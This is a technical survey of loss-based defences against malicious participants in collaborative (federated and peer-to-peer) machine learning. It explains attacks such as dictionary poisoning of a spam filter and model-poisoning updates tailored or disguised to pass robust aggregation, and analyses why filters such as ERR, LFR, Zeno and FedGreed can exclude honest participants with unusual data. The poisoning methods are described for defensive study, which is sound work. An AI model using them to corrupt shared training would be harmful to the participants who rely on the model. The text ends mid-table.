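# Loss-based filtering of updates in collaborative training, and its cost to honest participants

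## Collaborative training and the problem of malicious participants

In collaborative machine learning, several participants train a model together without pooling their data. Each trains on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the model. Hospitals and banks are the standard examples, since law or professional ethics often forbids them to share records with one another. But anyone who can contribute to the model can also damage it, and nobody else can inspect the data behind a contribution. Some defences therefore test how each contribution changes the model's loss, a measure of its error, and discard those that appear to make the model worse. This test can also discard honest contributions from participants with unusual data, which may be ones the others could have learned from.

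### One round of training

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a long list of adjustable numbers. The loss is a single number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples, so lower is better. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. Training takes many small steps against the gradient. Each step replaces the parameters w with w − η∇L(w), where ∇L(w) is the gradient of the loss L and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

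*On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Raynal and Troncoso, 2024) divides a round of collaborative training into three steps. In the first, local training, every participant starts from the current parameters and runs gradient steps on its own data. Each participant then sends out an update, which may be a gradient, a change in the parameters or a new set of parameters. Finally, aggregation combines the updates into the starting point for the next round.

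The simplest way to combine participants' models is to average their parameters. The standard algorithm, federated averaging, weights each participant by the size of its data set, so the new parameters are the sum of (n_k/n)·w_k, where w_k is the parameters participant k sends, n_k is its number of examples and n is the total. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, used this algorithm with 21 Brazilian hospitals and 17,022 patients, and found that about five rounds were enough. They scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a patient who died above one who survived (0.5 is guessing). With a small neural network, the smallest hospital, which had 86 patients, gained 0.35 over a model trained on its own records (95% interval 0.06 to 0.62). Another hospital lost 0.09, which the paper attributes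 to its patient data being unlike the other hospitals'. At most of the hospitals, the interval for the gain included zero.

So participants do have a reason to collaborate, but some have more to gain than others. Raynal and Troncoso call a participant's possible gain its learning potential, the gap between how well it can do with its own data and how well it could do with everybody's.

Collaborative training has two common layouts. In federated learning, a central server collects the updates, aggregates them and sends back the result, so all participants share one model. In peer-to-peer learning, which has no server, participants send updates to their neighbours in a network and each aggregates what it receives, so their models can drift apart. The layout matters here mainly because it determines the evaluator, the party that judges incoming updates. In federated learning the evaluator is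 the server, which may hold no data of its own, while in peer-to-peer learning each participant judges the updates it receives using whatever data it has.

### What one bad update can do

Suppose three participants send the numbers 1, 2 and 3 respectively, so the average is 2. If the third participant sends 297 instead, the average is 100, and if it sends −303, the average is −100. It can move the average to any value, whatever the other two send. A real update may contain millions of numbers, but averaging treats each position separately, so the same arithmetic applies to every one. This is why *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a software library for testing defences, starts from the premise that a single participant can manipulate a plain average arbitrarily.

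The research literature calls such a participant "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing for a device that may behave in any way. The definition deliberately includes broken sensors and corrupted transmissions as well as saboteurs, because a defence that can withstand any update works regardless of motive. This report uses "malicious participant" in the same broad sense.

Participants who deliberately submit harmful updates usually have one of two aims, which Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) distinguish in their survey, *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*. An untargeted attack is meant to make the model worse overall or prevent training from converging. A targeted attack is meant to cause wrong outputs on chosen inputs without changing the rest of the model's behaviour, so average accuracy may hardly change.

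Even crude damage can go unnoticed if people look only at an average. Raynal and Troncoso trained a diabetes model among ten participants, two of them malicious, using three published defences in turn. The error rate settled at 32%, equal to the best result in the study whose set-up they had copied. But every final model predicted "no diabetes" for every patient, and the error rate was this low only because most people in the test data did not have diabetes.

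### Why honest participants disagree

Honest updates differ because they reflect different participants' data. This variation makes a malicious update harder to detect than it would be if honest updates were nearly identical. Such differences in data are usually called heterogeneity, and the data are described as "non-IID" (not independent and identically distributed).

*Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning* (Sheikhalishahi, Kaspar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much participants' data can differ. The study used five intensive-care databases from the United States, Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands to predict whether a reduction in a patient's ventilator pressure would last. The reduction lasted in 46% of recorded episodes in one database and 18% in another. The share of episodes that belonged to patients who died ranged from 9.3%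 in Bern to 51.5% in Amsterdam. Record-keeping also differed, with values for albumin, a routinely measured blood protein, missing 42% of the time in one database and 99% in another.

At all five sites, a model trained on local data beat the shared one by between 0.01 and 0.05 in AUC. Heterogeneity is probably not the only cause of that gap, because the shared model simply joined together decision trees grown at each site, and the paper lists this method among the likely causes. Even a model trained on all the records pooled in one place did no better on AUC than the local model at any site, so by that measure these hospitals had almost no learning potential to begin with.

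*Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* (Jackson, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied 22,234 people at six HIV clinics in five countries. The clinic in Haiti, which had 13,456 patients and an epidemic unlike the others', gained almost nothing from the shared model, while the small clinics in Honduras and Mexico gained considerably more. Size explains only part of this difference. When the researchers shuffled the records into six artificial clinics of the original sizes, so that only size differed, the pattern of gains no longer matched the real one. In a separate simulation, the shared model got worse on all four prediction tasks as the researchers made the clinics progressively less alike.

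Researchers who test defences rarely have access to real participants such as hospitals, so they divide a public set of labelled images unevenly among simulated ones. The most common method, according to Raj P V and colleagues, is to give each participant images from only a few classes. Another common method is to draw the fraction of each participant's images that comes from each class at random from a Dirichlet distribution. This lets the experimenter vary the skew by degrees through a single parameter, α. Each participant holds only one class as α approaches zero, and all participants hold the same mixture as α grows without limit.

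It is now common to give every class the same α. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning shared models, writes this convention out in full. Under it, α = 0.1 means strong skew and α = 1 means mild skew. With ten classes, the chance that two random images from the same participant show the same class is (1 + α)/(1 + 10α) on average, which is 55% at α = 0.1 and 18% at α = 1. It would be 10% if every participant held an even mixture.

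Older values of α may not be directly comparable with current ones. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) explored this scale systematically but divided α among all ten classes, so an α of 1 in that paper corresponds to 0.1 today. The paper also showed that skew lowers accuracy even with no malicious participant present. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, plain federated averaging reached 30.1% accuracy in the most skewed settings, compared with 86% for ordinary training on pooled data.

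The Dirichlet method varies only the mix of classes. Hospitals also differ in their equipment and in what they record, and Raj P V and colleagues complain that most studies test a single, fairly simple kind of skew. Results on images divided this way are therefore a rough guide to how a filter would treat real institutions.

### Two families of filter

A distance-based filter judges an update by how far it lies from some reference point, such as the other updates or the evaluator's own. Four examples recur in the literature:

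- Krum scores each update by its distances to its nearest neighbours and keeps the one with the lowest score; Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.
- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value at each position.
- The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values at each position and averages the remainder.
- Clipping shortens any update that lies beyond a set distance from the reference point until it lies at that distance.

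In the earlier example the median of 1, 2 and 297 is 2, so the extreme value does no harm. But suppose the numbers are 1, 2 and 9, and the 9 comes from an honest hospital with unusual patients. The average is 4, but the median is still 2, as it would be if that hospital had sent 3.

This is true of every rule for combining updates, not only the median. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) measures a rule by the worst-case ratio of the squared distance between its output and the average of the honest updates to the variance of those honest updates. If f of the n participants are malicious, any n − f of the updates may be the honest ones, since the evaluator does not know which they are. No rule can bring this worst-case ratio below f/(n − 2f), which for ten participants is a third if two are malicious and 2 if four are. The possible error therefore grows with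 the disagreement among honest participants.

In addition to the updates themselves, a loss-based filter uses evaluation data, which are examples with known answers on which the evaluator can measure the model's loss or error. In one typical version, the evaluator builds the new model with and without a given update, compares the two losses, and drops the update if including it raises the loss. Published algorithms differ in what they compare and how they use the comparison to decide, but all of them judge an update by its effect on the model rather than its position relative to the other updates. This is attractive because an update may lie far from the others and still improve the model, or lie close to them and do harm. However, the evaluator can measure the effect only on the examples it has.

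### Two kinds of error

Any filter can drop an honest, useful update (wrongful exclusion) or let a harmful one through (wrongful acceptance). Raynal and Troncoso call wrongful acceptance a false positive, because a positive result in their test means that the update is benign. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that heterogeneity makes both errors more likely, since a defence may reject useful updates from participants with minority data or accept malicious updates that resemble honest outliers. Farhadkhani (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, notes that honest updates also drift in ways that are hard to tell from malice when participants take many local steps between rounds to save on communication.

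In an experiment in *FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026), whether filtering helped depended on the attack. Ten participants, three of them malicious, trained on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.3. When the malicious updates were large random noise, plain averaging ended at 9.4% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes, while Multi-Krum, a distance-based filter, reached 72.6%. When the malicious updates were small disturbances within the normal spread of honest updates, plain averaging reached 68.1% and Multi-Krum only 38.7%. Al-Masri argues that distance-based rules discard honest participants whose updates merely differ, while letting the disguised updates through. The results fit that explanation, but final accuracy does not show which updates were dropped, and Al-Masri is promoting a rival method. Multi-Krum also had the advantage of being set to the true number of malicious participants. This type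 of rule removes a fixed number of updates per round whether or not anyone is malicious, so an evaluator who allows for three attackers in an entirely honest group of ten loses three honest updates every round.

How much a filter excludes depends on its strictness, which may be set as a threshold or, as here, a number of updates to drop. Rejecting every update prevents wrongful acceptance, but each participant then trains alone, and the 86-patient hospital is again limited to its own data. If the evaluator accepts every update, nobody is excluded, but a single sender can corrupt the model. A useful filter would fall between these extremes and prevent wrongful acceptance without causing so much wrongful exclusion that participants no longer have a reason to collaborate. Raynal and Troncoso argue that loss-based filters cannot do this, because an evaluator whose data are good enough to judge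 updates reliably has little left to learn from them.

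## How loss-based filters score and select updates

That argument applies to loss-based filters as a class, and Raynal and Troncoso base it on a general formula. The evaluator gives an update θ the score

R(θ) = π(θ; D) − π(θ*; D),

where D is the evaluation data, π measures how the model behaves on those data (usually its loss), and θ* is a reference for comparison. A positive score means that the update did worse than the reference. To turn the formula into a working filter, a designer has to choose the measure, the data, the reference and a rule for converting scores into decisions.

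The usual measures are the error rate, which is the share of evaluation examples the model gets wrong, and the loss. For classifiers the loss is normally cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. If an update raises p from 0.6 to 0.7 on some image, the loss on that image falls from 0.51 to 0.36, but the error rate stays the same because the answer was already right. Loss therefore reflects much smaller effects than the error rate does. A few examples can also dominate the loss. An image with p = 0.0001 adds 9.2 to the total, as much as 18 images with p = 0.6.

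Most of the server-based methods below assume that the server has evaluation data. In peer-to-peer learning, a participant can evaluate updates on its own training data, which it already has but which reflect only its own situation.

Raynal and Troncoso found no published loss-based filter that compares updates against a reference fixed in advance. Loss falls during training, so a fixed reference would be too strict in early rounds or too lenient in late ones. Designers instead use a reference that changes during training, such as the current shared model, the model that would result without the update, or the evaluator's own model.

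Finally, the evaluator uses the scores to choose which updates to accept. It can accept every update whose score meets a threshold, which may be all or none of them. It can also rank the updates and drop a fixed number of the worst, which, like Multi-Krum, requires an estimate of how many participants are malicious. In a greedy search, it adds updates one at a time as long as each addition improves the result.

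### Reject on Negative Impact

The approach comes from email filtering. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) described an attack on SpamBayes, a program that learns to recognise spam from its users' mail. The attacker sends messages that contain an entire dictionary. After training on them as spam, SpamBayes treats ordinary words as signs of spam and starts to block legitimate mail. Attack messages amounting to 1% of the training set were enough to make the program useless.

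The Reject on Negative Impact defence measures the effect of each message before admitting it to the training set. It draws 20 training messages and 50 evaluation messages at random from the existing mail. It trains SpamBayes on the 20 messages with and without the candidate, then compares how many mistakes the two versions make on the 50. It does this for five separate draws, averages the results, and rejects the candidate if the average harm is large. With so few training messages, a single addition can have a visible effect.

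Nelson and colleagues tested the defence on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Every attack message reduced the number of legitimate emails classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25 in an evaluation set. No ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4, so any threshold between those figures separated the two groups perfectly. The test was small and included no legitimate emails among the harmless candidates, so it doesn't show how often the defence would wrongly exclude legitimate mail.

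The defence failed against a more focused attack, in which the attacker fills messages with words likely to appear in a particular future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attack mainly affects that email, and the evaluation set may contain nothing like it.

### ERR and LFR

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, adapted this method to federated learning, where the server cannot inspect training examples and can only test the models that participants send. Their filters work on top of an existing rule for combining models, such as the trimmed mean. In each round the server does the following:

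1. It combines all the models it has received into a model A.
2. For each participant in turn, it combines everyone else's models into a model B.
3. It measures A and every B on its evaluation data, and scores each participant by A's result minus the corresponding B's.
4. It drops the c participants with the highest scores, where c is an upper limit on the number of malicious participants, and combines the remaining models.

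Error Rate based Rejection (ERR) uses the error rate in step 3, and Loss Function based Rejection (LFR) uses cross-entropy. Union combines the two by dropping every participant that either would drop. Because A is the same for everyone, the ranking depends only on B, so the server removes the participants whose exclusion leaves the model performing best.

With many participants, these differences become very small. If the combining rule is a plain average of 100 models, removing one model shifts the average by about a hundredth of the distance between that model and the average. An error rate measured on 100 examples can change only in steps of one percentage point, so under ERR many participants are likely to tie.

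Fang and colleagues tested the filters with 100 participants, 20 of them malicious, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The model was a simple linear classifier. The server had 100 evaluation examples, drawn at random from the test set, so they were of exactly the same kind as the examples used to measure the final error. The attackers knew only the data and models of the participants they controlled. They designed their updates to push the shared model in the opposite direction from the one it would otherwise have taken, and tailored them to a particular combining rule. Without an attack, the error rate was 0.14 with Krum, 0.12 with the trimmed mean and 0.13 with the median. Under attack it was as follows:

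| Combining rule | Attack tailored to | No filter | ERR | LFR | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Krum | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Trimmed mean | Krum | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Median | Krum | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Krum | Trimmed mean | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

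LFR worked best when the trimmed mean was under the attack designed for it, reducing the error from 0.23 to 0.12, the level without an attack. ERR reduced the error much less in the same case, probably because the error rate is a coarse measure.

LFR did little to improve Krum, which still had an error rate of 0.58, probably because Krum outputs a single participant's model. Leaving out any other participant usually doesn't change the output, so nearly all the scores are zero. If several malicious participants send near-copies of one model, leaving out the selected copy just makes Krum select another.

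In nine of the 18 comparisons, the error was higher with a filter than without. Fang and colleagues attribute these increases to the removal of honest models, although the error rates alone do not show which models the server dropped. They also warn that their defences make the model slower to adapt to new data, because participants with new data may look malicious.

With no attack, by contrast, adding a filter left the error unchanged to two decimal places, even though these rules drop c participants whether or not anyone is malicious. This is only weak evidence that excluding honest participants is harmless, because one participant's examples can largely replace another's in handwritten-digit data, and an average error rate may hide harm to a few participants.

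### Zeno

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno*, avoided the problem of very small differences by testing each update on its own. Let x be the current model, u the gradient a participant sends and γ the learning rate. The score is

f_r(x) − f_r(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²,

where f_r is the average loss on a few randomly chosen examples. The first two terms give the fall in loss if the server applied u alone. The last term is a penalty proportional to the squared length of the update, and ρ sets its weight. Here a higher score is better.

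For example, suppose the model has one parameter x, currently equal to 1, and the loss is x². Let γ be 0.1 and ρ be 0.0005, the values in the paper's main tests. The true gradient is 2. An honest update of 2 moves the parameter to 0.8 and scores 0.358, while a reversed update of −2 moves it to 1.2 and scores −0.442. An oversized update of 19 moves the parameter past the minimum to −0.9. This still reduces the loss by 0.19, but the penalty lowers the score to about 0.01.

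The penalty favors small updates, which can do little damage even if they are malicious. It also addresses a problem with averaging the accepted updates. If the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, the averaged model's loss cannot exceed the average of the losses from applying each update separately. This isn't guaranteed for neural networks, and the penalty compensates for that in the paper's proof. However, a heavy penalty makes the ranking depend less on the fall in loss.

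The server ranks the m updates by score and averages the best m − b, where b must be at least the number of malicious participants. Krum and the median need an honest majority, but this method in principle needs only one honest participant, because adding malicious updates to a ranked list of honest ones cannot lower the score at any given place. The third-best update overall, for instance, scores at least as high as the third-best honest update. The average may therefore include a malicious update, but only one that scores at least as well as some honest update.

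The server draws new evaluation examples in each round, and only after all the updates have arrived. An attacker who knew the examples in advance could design an update that did well on them and badly on everything else. Malicious participants may know the distribution the examples come from, but they cannot tailor an update to the particular draw.

Xie and colleagues conclude that one evaluation example per round would be enough in theory, because their bound on training progress does not depend on how noisy the score is. The proof does not support this conclusion. It treats the accepted updates as fixed when it averages over the possible draws of evaluation examples, but the draw determines which updates the server accepts.

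A server that scores updates on too few examples can select a harmful one. Suppose that the model's only parameter is at 0, and that the loss is (x − 1)²/2 for half of all examples and (x + 1)²/2 for the other half. The average loss is lowest at 0, so an honest participant with plenty of data sends a gradient close to zero. A malicious participant sends an update that moves the parameter to 1, which doubles the average loss from 0.5 to 1. If the server draws a single example, half the time that example's loss is lowest at 1, and the server selects the malicious update. With four examples, all four must be of that kind, which happens in one round out of 16.

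The number was four in the paper's tests, in which 20 participants trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. In one set of tests, the faulty participants trained on wrong labels. Zeno performed about as well as Krum when eight participants were faulty, and much better than Krum, the median or a plain average when 12 were. In another set, the faulty participants all sent the same reversed gradient. With 12 of them, only Zeno prevented training from breaking down completely. The tests with eight faulty participants were less demanding, since even a plain average withstood the reversed gradients, which were fewer than the honest ones and no larger. None of these tests included an attacker who designed updates to pass Zeno's scoring.

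Xie and colleagues found faulty gradients harder to distinguish from honest ones when the participants had different data. Zeno still made reasonable progress against wrong labels, while the other rules, especially Krum, did much worse. However, the server still had access to the entire training set, as in the paper's example of volunteer computing, where a coordinator hands out parts of its own data to helpers. Such a coordinator can choose evaluation examples that represent every participant, however unusual, but a server that coordinates hospitals has no such data. The test therefore covers the most favourable form of heterogeneity, and even for that case the paper proves only a looser error bound.

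### Zeno++ and approximate scores

In asynchronous training, the server updates the model as soon as any participant responds, so it never has a full set of updates to rank. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, therefore use a threshold. They also replace the direct measurement of loss with a cheaper approximation. The server computes a gradient v on its own evaluation data, rescales the incoming gradient g to the same length as v, and accepts it if

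γ⟨v, g⟩ − ρ‖g‖² ≥ −γε.

The inner product ⟨v, g⟩ increases as the two gradients align, and γ⟨v, g⟩ approximates the fall in loss from a small step along g. Since v and g have equal length, dividing both sides of the condition by γ‖v‖² shows that the cosine of the angle between them must be at least ρ/γ − ε/‖v‖². Zeno++ is therefore derived as a loss-based filter but works much like a distance-based one, with the server's own gradient as the reference point. A larger ρ makes the filter stricter, while a larger ε lets through more updates, both honest and malicious.

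To save computation, the server may recompute v only once every k updates. Unlike Zeno, Zeno++ does not assume that the server holds the training data. The evaluation set can be small and come from a third party, or from trusted participants who add noise to their data before sharing them. However, the convergence proof requires gradients on this set to stay close to those on the participants' data, so Zeno++ still relies on a version of Zeno's assumption.

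Researchers still use this kind of score. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) combines an angle test with a loss test adapted from Zeno, using a more accurate, second-order approximation of the fall in loss. The server also combines the accepted updates with a robust rule, then trains the resulting model further on its own data.

### Peer-to-peer filters

Without a server, each participant has to judge the models its neighbours send. *RD-SVM* (Yang and Bajwa, 2016) proposed a method for support vector machines, which in their basic form separate two classes with a straight boundary. They use the hinge loss, which is zero for an example on the correct side of the boundary by a sufficient margin and rises steadily as the example moves towards the wrong side. According to Raynal and Troncoso, a participant calculates the hinge loss of each model it receives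 and rejects any that has a higher loss than its own current model.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent*, point out that RD-SVM uses all the data samples in every round, which suits small linear classifiers better than neural networks. Their method, UBAR, reduces the computation by filtering in two stages. In each round, a participant first shortlists the neighbours whose parameters are closest to its own. The length of the shortlist depends on the share of neighbours it believes to be honest. It then calculates the loss of each shortlisted model on a random sample of its own training data and keeps the models that do at least as well as its own. It averages these models and mixes the result with its own parameters to get the starting point for its next gradient step.

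The loss test can catch harmful models that lie close to honest ones, but it takes more computation than measuring distances, so UBAR applies it only to the shortlist. In the paper's timings, combining the models took 0.55 seconds per round with UBAR, 0.26 with the median and 4.36 with Krum.

If no shortlisted model passes the loss test, UBAR uses the one with the lowest loss. A participant therefore never trains alone, but it may use a model with a higher loss than its own. In their tests, Guo and colleagues gave equal weight to the participant's own parameters and the accepted models, so such a model could have considerable influence.

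Those tests used MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 30 honest participants, any two of them connected with probability 0.4. Malicious participants made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the network. They sent random parameters, reversed the signs of their parameters, or used an attack designed to look like honest variation. Guo and colleagues judged each method by the accuracy of the worst-performing honest participant, a stricter measure than the average. UBAR succeeded in every case. When half the network was malicious, all the other rules failed against both the reversed parameters and the disguised attack.

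However, the paper's model of peer-to-peer learning assumes that all participants draw their data from the same distribution. Each participant's data are then a fair sample of everyone's, so a neighbour's model that does poorly on them is probably worse. With heterogeneous data, the neighbour's model may do poorly only because it is suited to different examples. The comparison also favours the participant's own model, which has already trained on the data used for the test.

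### FedGreed

ERR, LFR and Zeno need an upper limit on the number of malicious participants, and UBAR needs an estimate of the share of honest ones. *FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) needs neither. Its server uses a trusted evaluation dataset to determine how many models to combine in each round.

The server calculates the loss of every model it receives and sorts the models from lowest loss to highest. It starts with the best one, then tests whether averaging in the next model reduces the loss. If so, it keeps the new average and tries the following model. It stops at the first model that doesn't reduce the loss, or when the list ends. The current average becomes the new shared model.

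Suppose the model has one parameter, the server's loss is x², and participants send 1, −1.2, 2 and −2.1. The server starts with 1, which has a loss of 1. Adding −1.2 brings the average to −0.1 and the loss down to 0.01, even though −1.2 is a worse model than 1. Under RD-SVM's rule, a participant whose own model was 1 would reject −1.2 and miss this improvement. Adding 2 next would raise the average to 0.6 and the loss to 0.36, so the server stops and keeps the average of −0.1.

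In this example, the search stops before reaching the average of all four models, −0.075, which has an even lower loss of about 0.006. Kritharakis and colleagues describe the method as choosing the best of the N possible running averages for N participants, but their algorithm stops at the first failure and so can miss a better average later in the list. Testing all N averages would fix this with modest extra computation. Testing every possible subset would be impractical because the number of subsets doubles with each additional participant.

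On the server's evaluation data, the result is never worse than the best single model the server received. So if at least one participant is honest, each round makes at least as much progress on that data as one honest participant would have made alone, however many others are malicious. This is a modest guarantee, because collaborative training aims to do better than any participant could alone.

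The filter selects models using only the server's data, so its selection also depends on how well those data represent the task. Kritharakis and colleagues note that the participants' combined data may describe the task much better, and give this as the server's reason for collaborating.

Kritharakis and colleagues compare FedGreed with an earlier method that also scores models on the server's data but divides them into two clusters by loss and keeps the cluster with the lower losses. The cutoff between clusters adapts to the losses in each round. But unless all the losses are equal, the method discards one cluster even when every participant is honest.

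### The methods by design choice

| Method | Measure | Evaluation data | Reference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject on Negative Impact | Classification mistakes | Random draws from existing mail | Same classifier trained without the message | Threshold |
| ERR | Error rate | Server's evaluation set | Combined model without the update | Drop the c worst |
| LFR | Cross-entropy loss | Server's evaluation set | Combined model without the update | Drop the c worst |
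| Zeno | Fall in loss, minus a penalty for size | New random draw each round, representing all participants' data | Current shared model | Average the m − b best |
| Zeno++ | Approximate fall in loss, minus a penalty for size | Separate set held by the server | Current shared model or a recent version | Threshold |
| RD-SVM | Hinge loss | Participant's own data | Participant's own model | Reject if worse than the reference |
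| UBAR | Loss, after a shortlist by distance | Random sample of the participant's training data | Participant's own model | Keep if no worse than the reference; if none passes, take the best on the shortlist |
| FedGreed | Loss | Trusted set held by the server | Average of the models accepted so far | Greedy search |

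## Why honest updates from unusual data look harmful

An evaluator can measure loss accurately on correctly labelled examples and still drop an honest, useful update. The update may raise the loss on the evaluator's data because it reflects a kind of data the evaluator lacks. Whether it does depends on the update's direction and length, and on how far training has progressed.

### When an update lowers the evaluator's loss

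Let f_S be the evaluator's loss, x the current model, g the gradient a participant sends and γ the learning rate. Applying this update alone moves the model to x − γg and changes the evaluator's loss by about

−γ⟨∇f_S(x), g⟩ + (Lγ²/2)‖g‖²,

where L is the curvature of the loss, meaning the rate at which its slope changes. The first term, which Zeno++ also uses, is negative when g points in broadly the same direction as the evaluator's own gradient. The second term is always positive. It corrects for the change in slope along the way, which makes a long step less useful than the slope at the starting point suggests. If L is the largest curvature anywhere, the formula gives an upper limit on the change, so an update is certain to lower the loss whenever the total is negative.

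If φ is the angle between the two gradients, the total is negative when

‖∇f_S(x)‖ cos φ > (Lγ/2)‖g‖.

The left side is negative at angles above 90°, so the update fails the condition whatever its length. At smaller angles, it can still fail if it is too long for that angle. An honest participant's update can fail for either reason when its data is unusual. Its gradient points towards a model that fits its own data, and is often long because the current model fits that data poorly.

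### A worked example

Suppose the model is a single number x, and each participant's loss is ½(x − c)², where c is the value of x that best fits its data. Of the ten participants, eight are honest with c = 0, one is honest with c = 5, and one is malicious. The evaluator's data have c = 0, and γ is 0.1. An honest participant's gradient is x − c, so its update moves the model a tenth of the way towards its c. The curvature is 1 everywhere, so the formula above is exact.

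| Current x | Evaluator's loss now | After a typical update | After the unusual participant's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.08 |
| −0.5 | 0.125 | 0.101 | 0.001 |
| −0.2 | 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.051 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

At x = −1, the unusual participant's update helps the evaluator more than a typical one does, because all the honest participants would move the model to the right and the unusual participant's step is longer. Given only the nine honest models, FedGreed would use the unusual one alone, because averaging in any of the others would raise the loss. At x = −0.2, the update still moves the model toward the evaluator's minimum but overshoots it. At x = 0, the evaluator's loss is already at its minimum. The update raises that loss by 0.125, so a filter that rejects any increase discards the update.

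Suppose for now that the malicious participant is absent and that the evaluator averages every honest update that does not raise its loss. If the model starts at −1, the evaluator accepts the unusual participant's updates for seven rounds and rejects them in every later round. The model then converges to 0. Without the filter, it would have converged to 5/9, which minimizes the average loss of the nine honest participants.

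The exclusion comes late because an untrained model fits no one's data well, so honest participants at first agree on which way to move it. As the model fits the evaluator's data better, the evaluator's gradient shrinks and the condition becomes harder to meet. At the minimum of f_S, no update can lower the loss. By then, only what makes the unusual participant different remains to be learned, and the filter keeps it out. A trial that covers only the early rounds could therefore miss the problem.

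Moving the model from 0 to 5/9 would raise each typical participant's loss by 0.15 and lower the unusual participant's from 12.5 to 9.9. The evaluator is wrong to exclude the update if the aim is to minimise the average loss of all honest participants, as it usually is in federated learning. However, a peer-to-peer participant that cares only about its own data would be right to reject it.

The example also exaggerates the conflict, because one number cannot equal both 0 and 5. A large neural network can often learn a rare class without forgetting the common ones. But an update computed only on the rare class may make the model predict that class for every input. Such an update looks harmful when the evaluator tests it alone, even if it would be useful combined with others.

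### Why the score does not reveal intent

Suppose that at x = 0 the malicious participant also sends −5. The evaluator again obtains a model at 0.5 and a loss of 0.125. A rule that uses only this score must treat the two senders alike. If it accepts both for the rest of training, the model settles at 1, well beyond the honest optimum of 5/9. If it rejects both, the model stays at 0.

*Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* describes updates that significantly raise the server's loss, or fail to improve it, as "unuseful or malicious", and recommends filtering them out. In the example, however, the honest update of −5, applied alone at x = 0, helps the group by lowering the average loss of the nine honest participants from 1.39 to 1.24. An update of +5 would raise that average to 1.79, yet both updates take the evaluator's loss to 0.125. The score therefore doesn't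 show motive, and it can be the same for an update that helps the group and one that harms it.

A ranking rule can make both kinds of error in one round. Suppose the server drops only the worst-ranked update, because there is one malicious participant. If that participant sends +4, the model moves to −0.4, where the evaluator's loss is 0.08, so the malicious update ranks above the unusual participant's. The server then drops the honest update and includes the malicious one in the average.

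### Gradients from different classes

Real models have many parameters, but differences in the mix of classes produce much the same conflict. Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity*, show that an honest participant's gradient is approximately

g ≈ Σ_c p_c μ_c,

where p_c is the fraction of its examples in class c and μ_c is the average gradient for that class over everyone's data. They give the examples of hospitals that specialise in certain diseases and phone users of different ages who photograph different things. The approximation requires enough examples of each class, and it assumes that a class looks the same wherever it occurs. In a small test on Iris, a dataset of measurements from three species of flower, the three class gradients pointed in very different directions even as the model learned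 to tell the species apart.

The same formula applies to the evaluator, with its own class fractions s_c. For a participant who holds only class d, the inner product in the condition above becomes

⟨∇f_S, g⟩ ≈ s_d‖μ_d‖² + Σ_{c≠d} s_c⟨μ_c, μ_d⟩.

The first part counts in the participant's favour, in proportion to how common class d is in the evaluation data. The rest is often negative, because raising the probability the model gives to one class lowers the probabilities of the others. If the evaluator has few examples of class d, the negative part can outweigh the first, in which case an honest update that teaches the model class d raises the evaluator's loss.

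### FedGreed under mild and strong skew

Designers of loss-based filters often expect honest updates to have low losses. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025), which presents the two-cluster method described earlier, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues reason that honest participants with identically distributed or similar data will tend to have lower losses on the server's data. The same four researchers designed FedGreed for participants whose data differ, and their experiments show how far a loss-based filter can cope with skewed data and where it fails.

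Kritharakis and colleagues had ten participants train image classifiers for 50 rounds on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing in ten classes). They divided the training images with either mild skew (α = 1) or strong skew (α = 0.1). The server scored models on half of each dataset's test images and measured accuracy on the other half.

Three, five or eight participants turned malicious at round 10 and stayed malicious. In one attack they trained on systematically wrong labels, and in the other they added random noise to their updates. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the rounds under attack and over three runs. Each cell shows FedGreed's result, then the best result among the plain average, trimmed mean, median, Krum and Multi-Krum.

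| Dataset | Malicious | Wrong labels, mild skew | Wrong labels, strong skew | Noise, mild skew | Noise, strong skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 63.16 / 56.21 | 43.52 / 34.83 | 63.35 / 63.36 | 10.15 / 23.83 |
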